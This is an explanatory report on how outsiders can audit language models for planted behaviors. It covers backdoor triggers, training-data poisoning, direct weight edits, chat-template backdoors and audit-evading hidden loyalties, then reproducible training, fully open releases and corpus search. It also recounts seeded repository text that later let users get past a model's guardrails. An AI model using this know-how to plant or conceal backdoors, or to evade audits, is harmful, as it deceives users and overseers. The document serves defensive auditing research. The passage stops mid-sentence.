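# Open training data and reproducible training as preconditions for auditing model behavior

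## What an outsider must establish to rule out a planted behavior

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Almost everything it does depends on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on examples. Many developers publish the weights so that anyone can run the model, but fewer publish the training data and a complete training recipe. A weights-only release, usually called "open weights", leaves these out. A fully open release includes the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The difference matters to auditors, who try to find out from outside how a model behaves and why.

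An auditor may want to know whether a model has a planted behavior, which is a behavior that someone deliberately put into it and did not disclose. Suppose an employee trains a company's shopping assistant to recommend a shop called Northgate whatever the prices elsewhere. This planted behavior is easy to detect, because anyone who asks for enough recommendations will notice it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say that repeated questioning also finds political bias, because it shows up everywhere.

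A more careful employee would train the assistant to favor Northgate only when the customer's message contains the words "before the long weekend", and to compare prices honestly otherwise. This is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case that phrase. The triggered behavior, here the dishonest recommendation, is called the payload.

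*Gaperon* (2025) provides a harmless, real example of triggers added to the training data of English-French models. The team added 25,600 samples in which three Latin words come just before a switch from English to French, and another 25,600 in which a different trigger comes just before a switch to German. In the 24-billion-parameter model, the triggers worked 99.3% and 99.0% of the time. Because the team announced the triggers, they are not planted behaviors in the strict sense, but other researchers can practice on them.

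### How developers make a model, and where someone could interfere

Before training, the developer sets the model's weights to random starting values. A generator produces these from a single number, the seed, which also fixes later choices such as the order of the training documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trainer who runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with access to the weights and the data. The proof covers two simple kinds of network and rests on cryptographic assumptions. It does not show how to plant such a backdoor in a language model, but it gives an outsider enough reason to ask where the seed came from.

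Pretraining comes next and takes most of the time. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for Olmo 3, a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, a stage called "midtraining", and on 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, to teach them to handle long documents.

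A poisoned document is a training document that someone inserted to plant a behavior. Because much of the training text at this stage comes from the public web, that person need not work for the developer. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put text into public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Someone outside the developer who tries this cannot know whether the developer's filters will remove the text.

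Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards good attempts. The Northgate employee could write a few hundred conversations for the fine-tuning set, mark the Northgate answer as the better one of a pair, or bias the scoring rule. Most developers keep this data private, so the attacker is probably an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also vet this data less strictly than web text.

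An attacker can plant a behavior without any training, because anyone who can write to the file containing a model's weights can change them directly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called BadEdit that installs a backdoor this way using only about 15 samples. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, put triggers into other models by editing their weights. Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes a lower priority because they are easy to spot, but they are considering crude changes, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise. A small, targeted edit may not be as easy to spot. Banerjee and Aarne do worry that an attacker could train a poisoned model separately and replace the real weights with the poisoned ones.

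The last thing to check is the software, since code that loads the data can add documents and code that saves the weights can alter them. A release also includes small files alongside the weights. One of these, the chat template, formats a conversation into the text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that altering the template can change a model's behavior without changing the weights.

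### Why testing the outputs does not settle the matter

Testing a suspicious model on ordinary prompts does little to rule out a backdoor, because the attacker chooses the trigger and will choose one that ordinary prompts almost never contain. If a million prompts drawn at random from ordinary use all get honest answers, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million such prompts trigger bad behavior. That result is useful for ruling out a behavior that doesn't depend on a rare trigger, such as an assistant always favoring Northgate.

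Testing every possible trigger phrase is also infeasible. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which one small model splits into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. That vocabulary allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 180,000 years, and an attacker could use a longer trigger.

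Some hidden behaviors have no fixed trigger phrase for an auditor to guess. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only in users who already showed certain extreme views. Auditors using five methods of questioning the models found nothing unless they already knew who the politician was. Even then, no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

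There are better ways to search for a trigger than guessing, and some examine the weights directly. Khilar's method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but it failed on all eight models whose attacker had trained against it, which the attacker did without weakening the backdoor. A search can prove that a trigger exists, but finding nothing is little evidence that there is none, which is the reason to examine how the model was made.

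### The reproducible build

Software engineers have had a version of this problem for decades. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which computers can run but people mostly cannot read. Users download the binary. Even if the source code is public and free of malicious code, someone who controls the machine that compiles it can add malicious code during compilation. Attackers did this to SolarWinds' Orion software in an attack that came to light in December 2020.

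The remedy is a reproducible build, which Lamb and Zacchiroli's *Reproducible Builds* defines as one where the same source and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical file, whoever does the building and wherever. Several strangers can then compile the program independently and publish checksums, which are short fingerprints of the result. If the checksum of a downloaded file differs from theirs, the user should not run it. Making builds reproducible is tedious because dates, folder names and the order of files on a disk all end up in binaries, but large projects have managed it. By 2021, over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in the development branch of Debian, a large Linux distribution, could be built reproducibly. The tools for the Go programming language have been reproducible since 2023, after their maintainers removed ten sources of variation, according to *reproducible builds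 in language package managers* (2026).

A matching checksum shows that the binary came from the source. Whether the source is honest is another matter. Lamb and Zacchiroli say that trust in the source comes from auditing it or, "more likely", from simply trusting its developers. (They also quote Ken Thompson's warning of 1984 that no amount of reading the source protects a user from untrusted code, which applies to compilers as well.)

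Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes applying the practice of reproducible builds to AI. The data, code and settings correspond to the source, training to the compiler, and the weights to the binary. The comparison works well up to a point. Weights, like binaries, are hard to read, and repeating the process that made them is a natural way to check where they came from. In practice, though, training the same model twice usually gives slightly different weights, because computers round their sums and the order of adding varies, and a training run costs vastly more than compiling a program.

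Reading training data does not reveal a planted behavior the way reading source code can. A programmer who reads a line of code that checks for "before the long weekend" and then returns "Northgate" knows what the program will do. Training data might instead contain a few hundred conversations, among billions of documents, in which a customer mentions the long weekend and the assistant suggests Northgate. Each conversation looks ordinary, and the behavior comes from their combined effect on the weights. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments in which a model learned both a trigger and its associated behavior by generalizing from examples that contained neither.

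Hatta concludes that because nobody can audit a huge model by reading it, the only available audit is procedural, checking that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. This is only half of an audit, because a poisoned dataset also produces the claimed output every time.

### What a clean verdict requires

To say that nobody planted anything, an outsider needs three things: a complete list of the inputs, a correspondence check and a content check.

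The list has to cover whatever could have shaped the model's behavior. Hatta's version includes the exact training text, the code that prepared it, the settings, the starting weights or their seed, the software versions and the hardware. The list should also include the post-training examples, the scoring rules and the files that ship with the weights. Even an honest developer may struggle to record all of this. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results. In post-training, it ran each stage several times with different settings, so the full recipe includes choices about which results to keep.

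A correspondence check tests whether the released weights came from the declared data, code and settings. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formalizes this problem for data. A Prover trains a model on data D\* and obtains weights W\*. It then gives a Verifier a transcript containing the settings, a series of checkpoints and the data D it claims to have used. A valid protocol accepts an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁. It also rejects, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any false transcript (one where D ≠ D\*) that an adversary could feasibly compute. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be much smaller than one half.

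If a transcript may start from any weights, the Prover can easily forge one by declaring that training started from W\*, the finished weights, and omitting the real training. The transcript therefore has to start from weights that the Verifier can confirm contain no planted behavior, such as weights generated from a seed that the Prover could not choose freely.

If the declared inputs reproduce the released weights to the last bit, from an innocent starting point, then the list of inputs omitted nothing that affected the weights. An approximate match proves much less. Choi and colleagues accept that a check that uses far less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to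 13 billion parameters.

A content check tests whether the declared data and code contain something that plants a behavior. It requires competent code review, asking who chose the seed and when, and searching an enormous amount of training text for something that may look ordinary.

| | Content check succeeds | Content check fails, or nobody has done it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correspondence check succeeds** | The weights came from the declared inputs, and the inputs appear clean. With a complete list, this is the clean verdict. | The weights came from the declared inputs, but those inputs may themselves plant a behavior. |
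| **Correspondence check fails, or nobody has done it** | The declared inputs appear clean, but the released weights may have come from something else. | The auditor knows nothing reliable about the model's origin and can only study the model itself. |

Suppose the Northgate employee's conversations are in the published dataset. Anyone who repeats the training will get exactly the released weights, including the backdoor, so the model will pass the correspondence check. Now suppose the employee used the conversations in the real training run but left them out of the published dataset. Readers will find nothing wrong with the published data, however long they inspect it. They would also miss a direct edit to the weights, or a swap. Only a correspondence check would expose any of these.

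Recent projects have concentrated on showing that a model matches its declared training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, present a model from the company Gensyn whose pretraining anyone can repeat step by step, with bit-identical results on different hardware. They say that this guarantees the model was "trained exactly as declared", and they acknowledge that it does not remove biases. They also say that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present, but this is an overstatement, because knowing every document is not enough to know what a model will learn from them. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the trainer produce a certificate that a model had no undeclared updates. With it, even a verifier who holds only the final weights can check whether a particular sample went into training. But the verifier must already have that sample in mind,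 so the certificate does little to help find a poisoned document that nobody suspects.

A failed check does not prove that a behavior was planted. Weights that do not match may result from tampering, or only from the rounding differences that honest retraining produces. A suspicious document in the dataset shows that someone may have tried to plant something, but the attempt may not have worked. A correspondence check can in principle end in certainty, because two files are either identical or not. If a content check finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to find a planted behavior if there was one.

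## What weights-only and fully open releases contain

An auditor can't begin either check until the developer releases something to examine. Developers call very different releases "open", so the auditor first has to find out what a particular release contains.

### A typical weights-only release

Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical weights-only model. Anyone can download its 32 billion parameters and run it. Alibaba has since released newer models, such as Qwen3.5, but Qwen 3 32B is a convenient example because Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with it in detail. They note that Alibaba did not publish its base model, the text predictor before post-training, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after that stage. If the Northgate employee had worked on this model, that comparison would have been useful because only one version would contain the backdoor.

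Alibaba also keeps the pretraining and midtraining data private, and this has already misled researchers. Several groups used reinforcement learning to improve the mathematical performance of models whose earlier training data they could not see. In some experiments, rewards unrelated to the right answer worked as well as correct rewards. Ettinger and colleagues attribute results like this to contamination, meaning that the models had seen the test questions during midtraining. An outsider who suspects contamination but has only the weights cannot search the training data for the questions.

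Some weights-only models have another hidden input because they learned partly by imitating a larger "teacher" model. These include the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models, according to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of a technical report. To know everything that shaped these models, an auditor would also need the teacher's history.

### Pythia

The first widely used fully open release was Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI published in 2023. EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a text collection called the Pile. It then trained each size again on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, for 16 models in all. Within each set, it trained every model on the same text in the same order. It also published 154 checkpoints of each model, which let researchers follow a model's behavior through training, as *Enough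 Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) explains.

An auditor can use this design to narrow down a search. Suppose a Pythia model begins to produce a strange phrase somewhere between two checkpoints. Most of the checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, and in that time the model reads about two billion tokens, less than 1% of its training text. Because the order is known, the auditor can look at those two billion tokens first. If the other sizes pick up the phrase at the same point, the text is a more likely cause than some accident of one run. (The search can still miss the cause, since a model may need to read several documents, spread over a much longer period, before its behavior visibly changes.)

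Pythia is now too weak for some kinds of research. PyTorchKR reports that the largest model does no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and solves fewer than 5% of the problems on a school mathematics test. The Pythia models can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. They were also only pretrained, so nobody can use the original models to practice finding behaviors planted during midtraining or post-training.

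### Olmo 3, Olmicro, Apertus and Marin

Olmo 3 is much closer to the models people use today. It comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the data for every training stage. The data for the base models is called Dolma 3, and the post-training data Dolci.

Ai2 published Dolma 3 in two forms. The "pools" contain the cleaned text available for selection (9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for midtraining and 640 billion for the long-document stage). The "mixes" contain the tokens Ai2 actually used, after selecting from the pools and repeating some of the text. A correspondence check needs the mixes, because a document that appears five times affects the weights differently from one that appears once. The pools help answer a question about content, namely whether Ai2 selected fairly. If the selection had left out every page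 critical of a shop called Northgate, comparing the mix with the pool could reveal this. The comparison would not reveal pages that Ai2 had removed earlier, during cleaning.

Dolci covers every stage of Olmo 3's post-training. It may be the most valuable part of the release for an auditor worried about insiders, since the Northgate employee would have worked in post-training. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had already used it to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples. Dolci still has some hidden inputs, because Ettinger and colleagues distilled the main post-training recipes from other models, including closed ones.

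Each version of a model also needs its own audit. Ai2 released Olmo 3 Think 32B in November 2025 and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B in December. To make the second model, Ettinger and colleagues resumed the first model's reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, training on the same dataset again. This changed the weights, so a finding about the November model might not hold for the December one.

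Ai2 released Olmicro on November 30, 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each went through pretraining, 100 billion tokens of midtraining and another 100 billion of long-document training. Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, except in the long-document stage of the four smaller models, where they were saved every 5,000. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could afford to repeat it.

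Ai2 pretrained each Olmicro model on about 2,000 tokens of text per parameter, not counting the parameters that represent individual tokens. The smallest model was therefore pretrained on 423 billion tokens and the largest on 5.07 trillion. If the largest model has a behavior that the smallest lacks, the cause may be its size or something in the additional 4.6 trillion tokens. An auditor could rule out the second explanation with Pythia.

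The Olmicro release contains only base models. Ai2 also reports experiments in which it post-trained them to do mathematics, but PyTorchKR points out that the release includes neither the resulting models nor the post-training code.

Two other projects have published fully open models at larger sizes. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, goes up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers used only openly available text and removed pages from sites whose owners had since opted out of web crawling. The Marin team at Stanford runs its experiments in public, including the failed ones. Ettinger and colleagues count both projects as fully open.

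### What each artifact allows an auditor to do

The last column of the table lists the releases known to include each artifact. Other releases may also include it.

| Artifact | What an auditor can do with it | Qwen 3 32B | Fully open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model, search it for triggers, and compare it with a rebuilt copy | Yes, but only after post-training | All five |
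| Starting weights | Begin a rebuild where the developer began, and check that nothing came before | No | Pythia, Olmo 3 |
| Exact training data | Search for poisoned documents, and repeat the training | No | All five, though one part of Pythia's data is no longer on its original host |
| Data order | Find which documents the model read between two checkpoints, and replay those steps | No | Pythia, Olmo 3 |
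| Training code | Look for code that adds documents or alters the weights | No | All five |
| Settings | Repeat the training in the same way, and ask who chose the seed | No complete recipe | All five |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find when a behavior appeared, and check the run in pieces | No | All five |
| Optimizer state | Replay steps from the middle of a run | No | Olmicro |
| Training logs | Compare a repeated run with the original as it goes along | No | Olmo 3, Olmicro |
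| Post-training data | Search the examples that an insider could most easily have changed | No | Olmo 3 (Pythia and Olmicro had no post-training) |

Optimizer state is the least familiar of these. The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight, and it takes account of earlier steps as well as the current one. The most common kind, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. Let g be the gradient at step t, which measures how the model's error on the current text would change if the weight w increased slightly. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly at the start of training, Adam computes:

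m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

w_t = w_{t−1} − η m_t / (√v_t + ε)

Here m is the average of recent gradients and v the average of their squares. The developer chooses the learning rate η, the constants β₁ and β₂ (both slightly below 1), and the tiny number ε that prevents division by zero. The third line contains m_t and v_t, which depend on every earlier step. An auditor who has a checkpoint's weights, the next batch of text and the code, but not the two averages, will calculate the wrong next weights even if the developer was honest.

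An auditor who lacks the saved optimizer state can still repeat training from two kinds of starting point. The first is the beginning of training, when the optimizer's two averages are zero and the starting weights are enough. Olmo 3 7B has a published checkpoint from step zero, and Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, started from it when they repeated the first two stages on Google's own chips. The second is any point where the developer reset the optimizer. PyTorchKR explains that Ai2 did this between the stages of Olmicro, loading only the weights each time, so an auditor could repeat Olmicro's midtraining from the last pretraining checkpoint without any saved averages. Olmo 3 carried its optimizer state from each stage to the next, so loading only the weights between its stages would give wrong results.

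A release can let others reconstruct the data order without listing it in full. In the Olmo 3 pipeline that Amirkhanyan and colleagues copied, the program joins all the documents, cuts the text into pieces of 8,192 tokens and shuffles the pieces with a fixed seed. Anyone with the same documents, code and seed can work out the order. If one document near the beginning were missing, the cuts in everything after it would shift and the whole order would change.

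Training logs are useful but limited. Amirkhanyan and colleagues compared their run with Ai2's published loss curve, which records how badly the model predicted its training text at each step. The two matched closely by the end of the first stage, but earlier in the project their model had seemed to be doing better than Ai2's. Tests on text from outside the training set revealed that a data-loading bug was making it memorize. If such a bug can look like an improvement on the loss curve, a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would barely change the curve.

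### What the standards require

Two standards for what an open AI system should include disagree about data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to Hatta's summary, developers must publish the complete code for training and running the system, the parameters, and "data information". They do not have to publish the data itself, only a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system from the same or similar data.

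The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes: Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. To reach Open Science, the top class, a developer must publish the raw training datasets, the intermediate checkpoints and the log files. The full list has 17 components.

Critics of data information compare it with the "preferred form for modification" that open-source software has always had to provide. For a program, this is the source code, since nobody would choose to edit the binary. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, argues that a similar dataset is not the original one, so the definition does not require that anyone be able to reproduce how the system was built. Some Debian developers go further and say that most models that satisfy the definition could not be included in Debian, because nobody may redistribute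 their training data as source.

The case for the Open Source Initiative's compromise is mainly legal. Hatta gives three reasons why a developer may be unable to publish a dataset that it was able to use:

- The text may contain personal information.
- The developer may have collected it under a text-and-data-mining exception, a rule in some countries' copyright law that lets people copy works in order to analyze them but does not let them pass the copies on.
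- It may include copyrighted works that the developer has no right to distribute.

A definition that required the data would exclude every system trained on such text, even if its developer were willing to be open. The Initiative has made data governance its priority for 2025 and 2026.

These are good reasons for a developer not to publish, but they do not help an auditor. Suppose the company with the shopping assistant satisfied the definition. A skilled outsider could read its description of the data, collect similar conversations and train a similar assistant. The new assistant might do equally well on every ordinary test, but it would compare prices honestly before the long weekend because its data would not include the Northgate employee's conversations. The outsider would therefore learn nothing about the company's own model. A description also gives a content check very little to search,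 since the 250 documents that can be enough for a backdoor would be covered by a phrase like "customer service conversations".

A developer that is not allowed to share its data could still let an auditor search it on the developer's own computers, which would avoid some of the privacy and copyright problems. But the auditor would still need a way to do the correspondence check, which confirms that the text on those computers is the text used to train the model.

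Hatta notes that someone who retrains a model with all 17 components of the Model Openness Framework's top class may still get different weights. Reproducing the weights bit for bit also requires controlling the arithmetic, as Gensyn did for OPEN-1B.

Licenses leave another gap. OpenMDW, the license published alongside the framework, and Apache 2.0, which Ai2 chose for Olmicro, are both permissive. A company may fine-tune an Olmicro model on private conversations and release only the new weights. Ai2's records would then document the original model, but the company's own training would be as hidden as Alibaba's.

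### When published data disappears

Publishing a dataset once does not ensure that auditors can get it later. EleutherAI built the Pile from 22 sources. One of these, Books3, contained the text of almost 200,000 books, many of them under copyright, and supplied about 12% of the training mix. In August 2023, a few months after the release of Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, the website The Eye removed Books3 in response to a demand from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group.

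Each training step of a Pythia model used 1,024 stretches of text from across the shuffled Pile, so practically every step included something from Books3, which makes up 12% of the data. An auditor who has only the other 21 sources can search 88% of the data for poisoned documents, but can correctly recompute almost none of the training steps. Other copies of Books3 survived, but an auditor who finds one has to worry about whether it is legal to use and whether it is complete. A developer could reduce the second worry by publishing a checksum of the dataset when the model comes out, because the checksum can stay public even if the text cannot.

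Ettinger and colleagues describe the published Olmo 3 data mixes as the actual tokens used in training. However, Amirkhanyan and colleagues list using "the publicly released data mix" as one of two ways they simplified Ai2's recipe, which suggests that the public mix differs somehow from the one Ai2 trained on. Any difference did not matter for their purpose, since their model's results matched anyway. It could matter a great deal for a correspondence check, because an exact match is impossible if even one document has changed.

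### How strong fully open models are

Fully open models would be of limited interest to auditors if they were all as weak as Pythia. At 32 billion parameters they were close to good weights-only models in late 2025. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3.1 Think 32B against Qwen 3 32B on 16 benchmarks, and it was ahead on seven. Some of the results were:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Apertus Instruct 70B |
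|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 0.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 26.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 9.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 70.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 27.9 |

Olmo did this with about a sixth of Qwen's training tokens. The results for Apertus show how much fully open models differ from one another. Apertus is more than twice the size of Olmo 3.1, but it is not a "thinking" model trained to reason at length before it answers, which probably explains much of the gap in mathematics.

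The base models are further behind. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B averages 54.6 in mathematics and 30.9 in programming, against 67.2 and 46.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The paper's own model, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo with a different internal design, scored only slightly higher than Olmo 3. Qwen's pretraining used almost seven times as much computation, so the gap reflects budgets more than any disadvantage of being open. Among very small models, Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests, close to SmolLM3 3B's 56.7, with less than half the training tokens. PyTorchKR adds that Olmicro is weaker than Qwen2.5 3B in mathematics and programming.

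All of these comparisons are between models of similar size, and the strongest models are much larger. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, wrote *Farewell Ai2* for Interconnects when he left the institute in 2026. He says that the Olmo models are far from the frontier, even for their size, and that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been and falling further. The gap is therefore growing at the stage of training that outsiders have most reason to inspect.

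### Whether Ai2 will keep training large models

Much of this work depends on one nonprofit, Ai2, and in 2026 there was some reason to doubt its plans. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left that year. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that the cost of open research at extreme scale was "extraordinary", and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money. He also said work on Olmo would continue. Lambert's farewell refers to a "rebuild" at the institute.

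Ai2 has money and computers for more training. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia are providing $152 million over five years for open models for science, and Hilf said the change of leadership did not affect this. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), published in May when the project's new computing cluster came online, Olmo research lead Iz Beltagy listed "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans. The announcement also includes an estimate that up to 82% of the effort of training a model can go into experiments before the final run, so the budget has to cover far more than the model Ai2 publishes.

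The best evidence that Ai2 has continued large-scale work since the summer is an announcement from October 1, 2026. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents new training software designed for models approaching a trillion parameters and calls it one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". Ai2 probably intends to train a large model with it, but the newest Olmo models it has trained from scratch, the Olmicro suite, have at most 2.7 billion parameters. For now, an auditor who wants a large Olmo model with a full record of its training still has to use the 32-billion-parameter models of 2025.

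## Searching a published training set for planted material

An auditor with a fully open release can try to search the training data for planted material. The search is hardest when the auditor has no suspect behavior to start from and so doesn't know what to look for.

Ai2 chose Olmo 3's pretraining text from a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens, or about 9.3 billion documents at roughly 1,000 tokens each. A person reading one document a minute, day and night, would need about 17,700 years to read a corpus that size. An auditor therefore has to search by computer, and the chance of success depends first on how much planted material there is to find.

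### How few poisoned documents can be enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to make three of the four behaviors they tested persist through post-training. The simplest behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger, needed only 0.001%. In a corpus of 9.3 trillion tokens, even 0.001% would be about 93,000 documents.

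Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning takes a nearly constant number of documents, so their percentage of the training data is the wrong thing to measure. This is the 250-document result that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination with three seeds. The planted behavior was again gibberish after a trigger.

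The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The same pattern appeared in two other experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint and planted a switch from English to German. They could resume the training faithfully because EleutherAI provides Pythia's optimizer states. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, and the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The company with the shopping assistant therefore probably can't counteract the Northgate employee's conversations by adding honest ones.

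The figure of 250 documents is not an established general rule. Gibberish is an easy behavior to learn, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviors need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and in the Pythia experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since reported backdoors that entered through the pretraining corpus and survived an otherwise clean post-training process. Finally, 9.3 trillion tokens is about 36 times the largest dataset in the 2025 experiments. The number of documents needed might start to rise between those sizes, though nothing in the results so far suggests it.

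If 250 is about right, a random sample is almost useless. The chance that a sample of one million documents contains at least one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − 10⁶ / (9.3 × 10⁹))²⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7%.

An auditor would need to sample about 111 million documents to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, and would then have to recognize it on reading it.

### Searching for exact phrases

An index makes it possible to search the whole corpus instead of a sample. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds one from a suffix array, which treats the corpus as one long string and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "before the long weekend" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, then subtracts to get the count. A corpus a thousand times larger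 needs only about ten more halvings.

The auditor searches an index for a phrase and gets back the number of times it occurs and the documents that contain it. The index takes 7 bytes per token. Liu and colleagues needed about two days on one 128-processor machine and 10 terabytes of disk to index 1.4 trillion tokens, and counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. At the same rates, indexing 9.3 trillion tokens would take about two weeks and 65 terabytes.

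In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) shrank the index to 44% of the size of the original text by compressing the two together. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. Searches are slower, at up to 25 seconds for a phrase of 1,000 characters, but that hardly matters to an auditor. A university group could build such an index, but often an auditor won't need to, since infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page lists public indexes that include the training data for OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, with 3.16 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

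A count of zero does not always mean that the text is absent. The public service matches only whole tokens, so it can miss a phrase that is split into different tokens in the training data. Users can also search for two phrases together, such as "long weekend" and "Northgate", but by default the service finds them only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. If one of the phrases has more than 50,000 matches, the service checks only a random subset of the documents containing it. According to Infini-gram's documentation, this can produce a count of zero for two common words.

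The bigger problem is that the auditor has to supply the phrase. Exact search is excellent for checking a list of known dangers, such as the triggers that the *Gaperon* team announced or the text that Pliny the Liberator left in code repositories. It is little help against a trigger that nobody has thought of. A search for "before the long weekend" would return a great many innocent travel pages, and without already suspecting something the auditor would have no reason to run it. (OLMoTrace avoids this difficulty by starting from something the model wrote, but that requires a suspicious output.)

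### Counting what the corpus contains

An auditor can compute corpus statistics without having a specific phrase to search for. For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) wrote tools that scan an entire corpus and report its most common word sequences, the web domains its pages came from, the lengths of its documents and the number of duplicates. They ran 16 analyses on ten corpora, using a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, plus a cluster of machines for searching.

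To find duplicates, the program computes a checksum of each document and looks for documents with the same one. About half of the documents in RedPajama, a widely used training corpus, have an exact copy. Another check is to graph how many documents have each length. The graph should be smooth, so a spike suggests that a program produced or cut a batch of documents. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone cut documents in a mathematics dataset to that length. In a corpus called C4, which has no exact duplicates, spikes revealed pages that a phone-lookup site had generated from one template.

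A careless attacker who used a template thousands of times might show up in the same way, but a group of 250 documents almost certainly would not. The most repeated document in RedPajama occurs about 214,000 times, so even 250 identical copies would be far down a list of the most repeated documents. Changing a single character also gives a document a different checksum, so slightly altered copies would not match.

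These tools should do better on post-training datasets, which are far smaller. An auditor who counted the shop names in the shopping assistant's fine-tuning conversations might well notice that one shop came up more often than its rivals. The auditor wouldn't need to know about the long weekend, only that an employee might want to influence recommendations.

### Looking for documents that stand out

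Anomaly detection gives every document a score for strangeness and flags the extremes. A common score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

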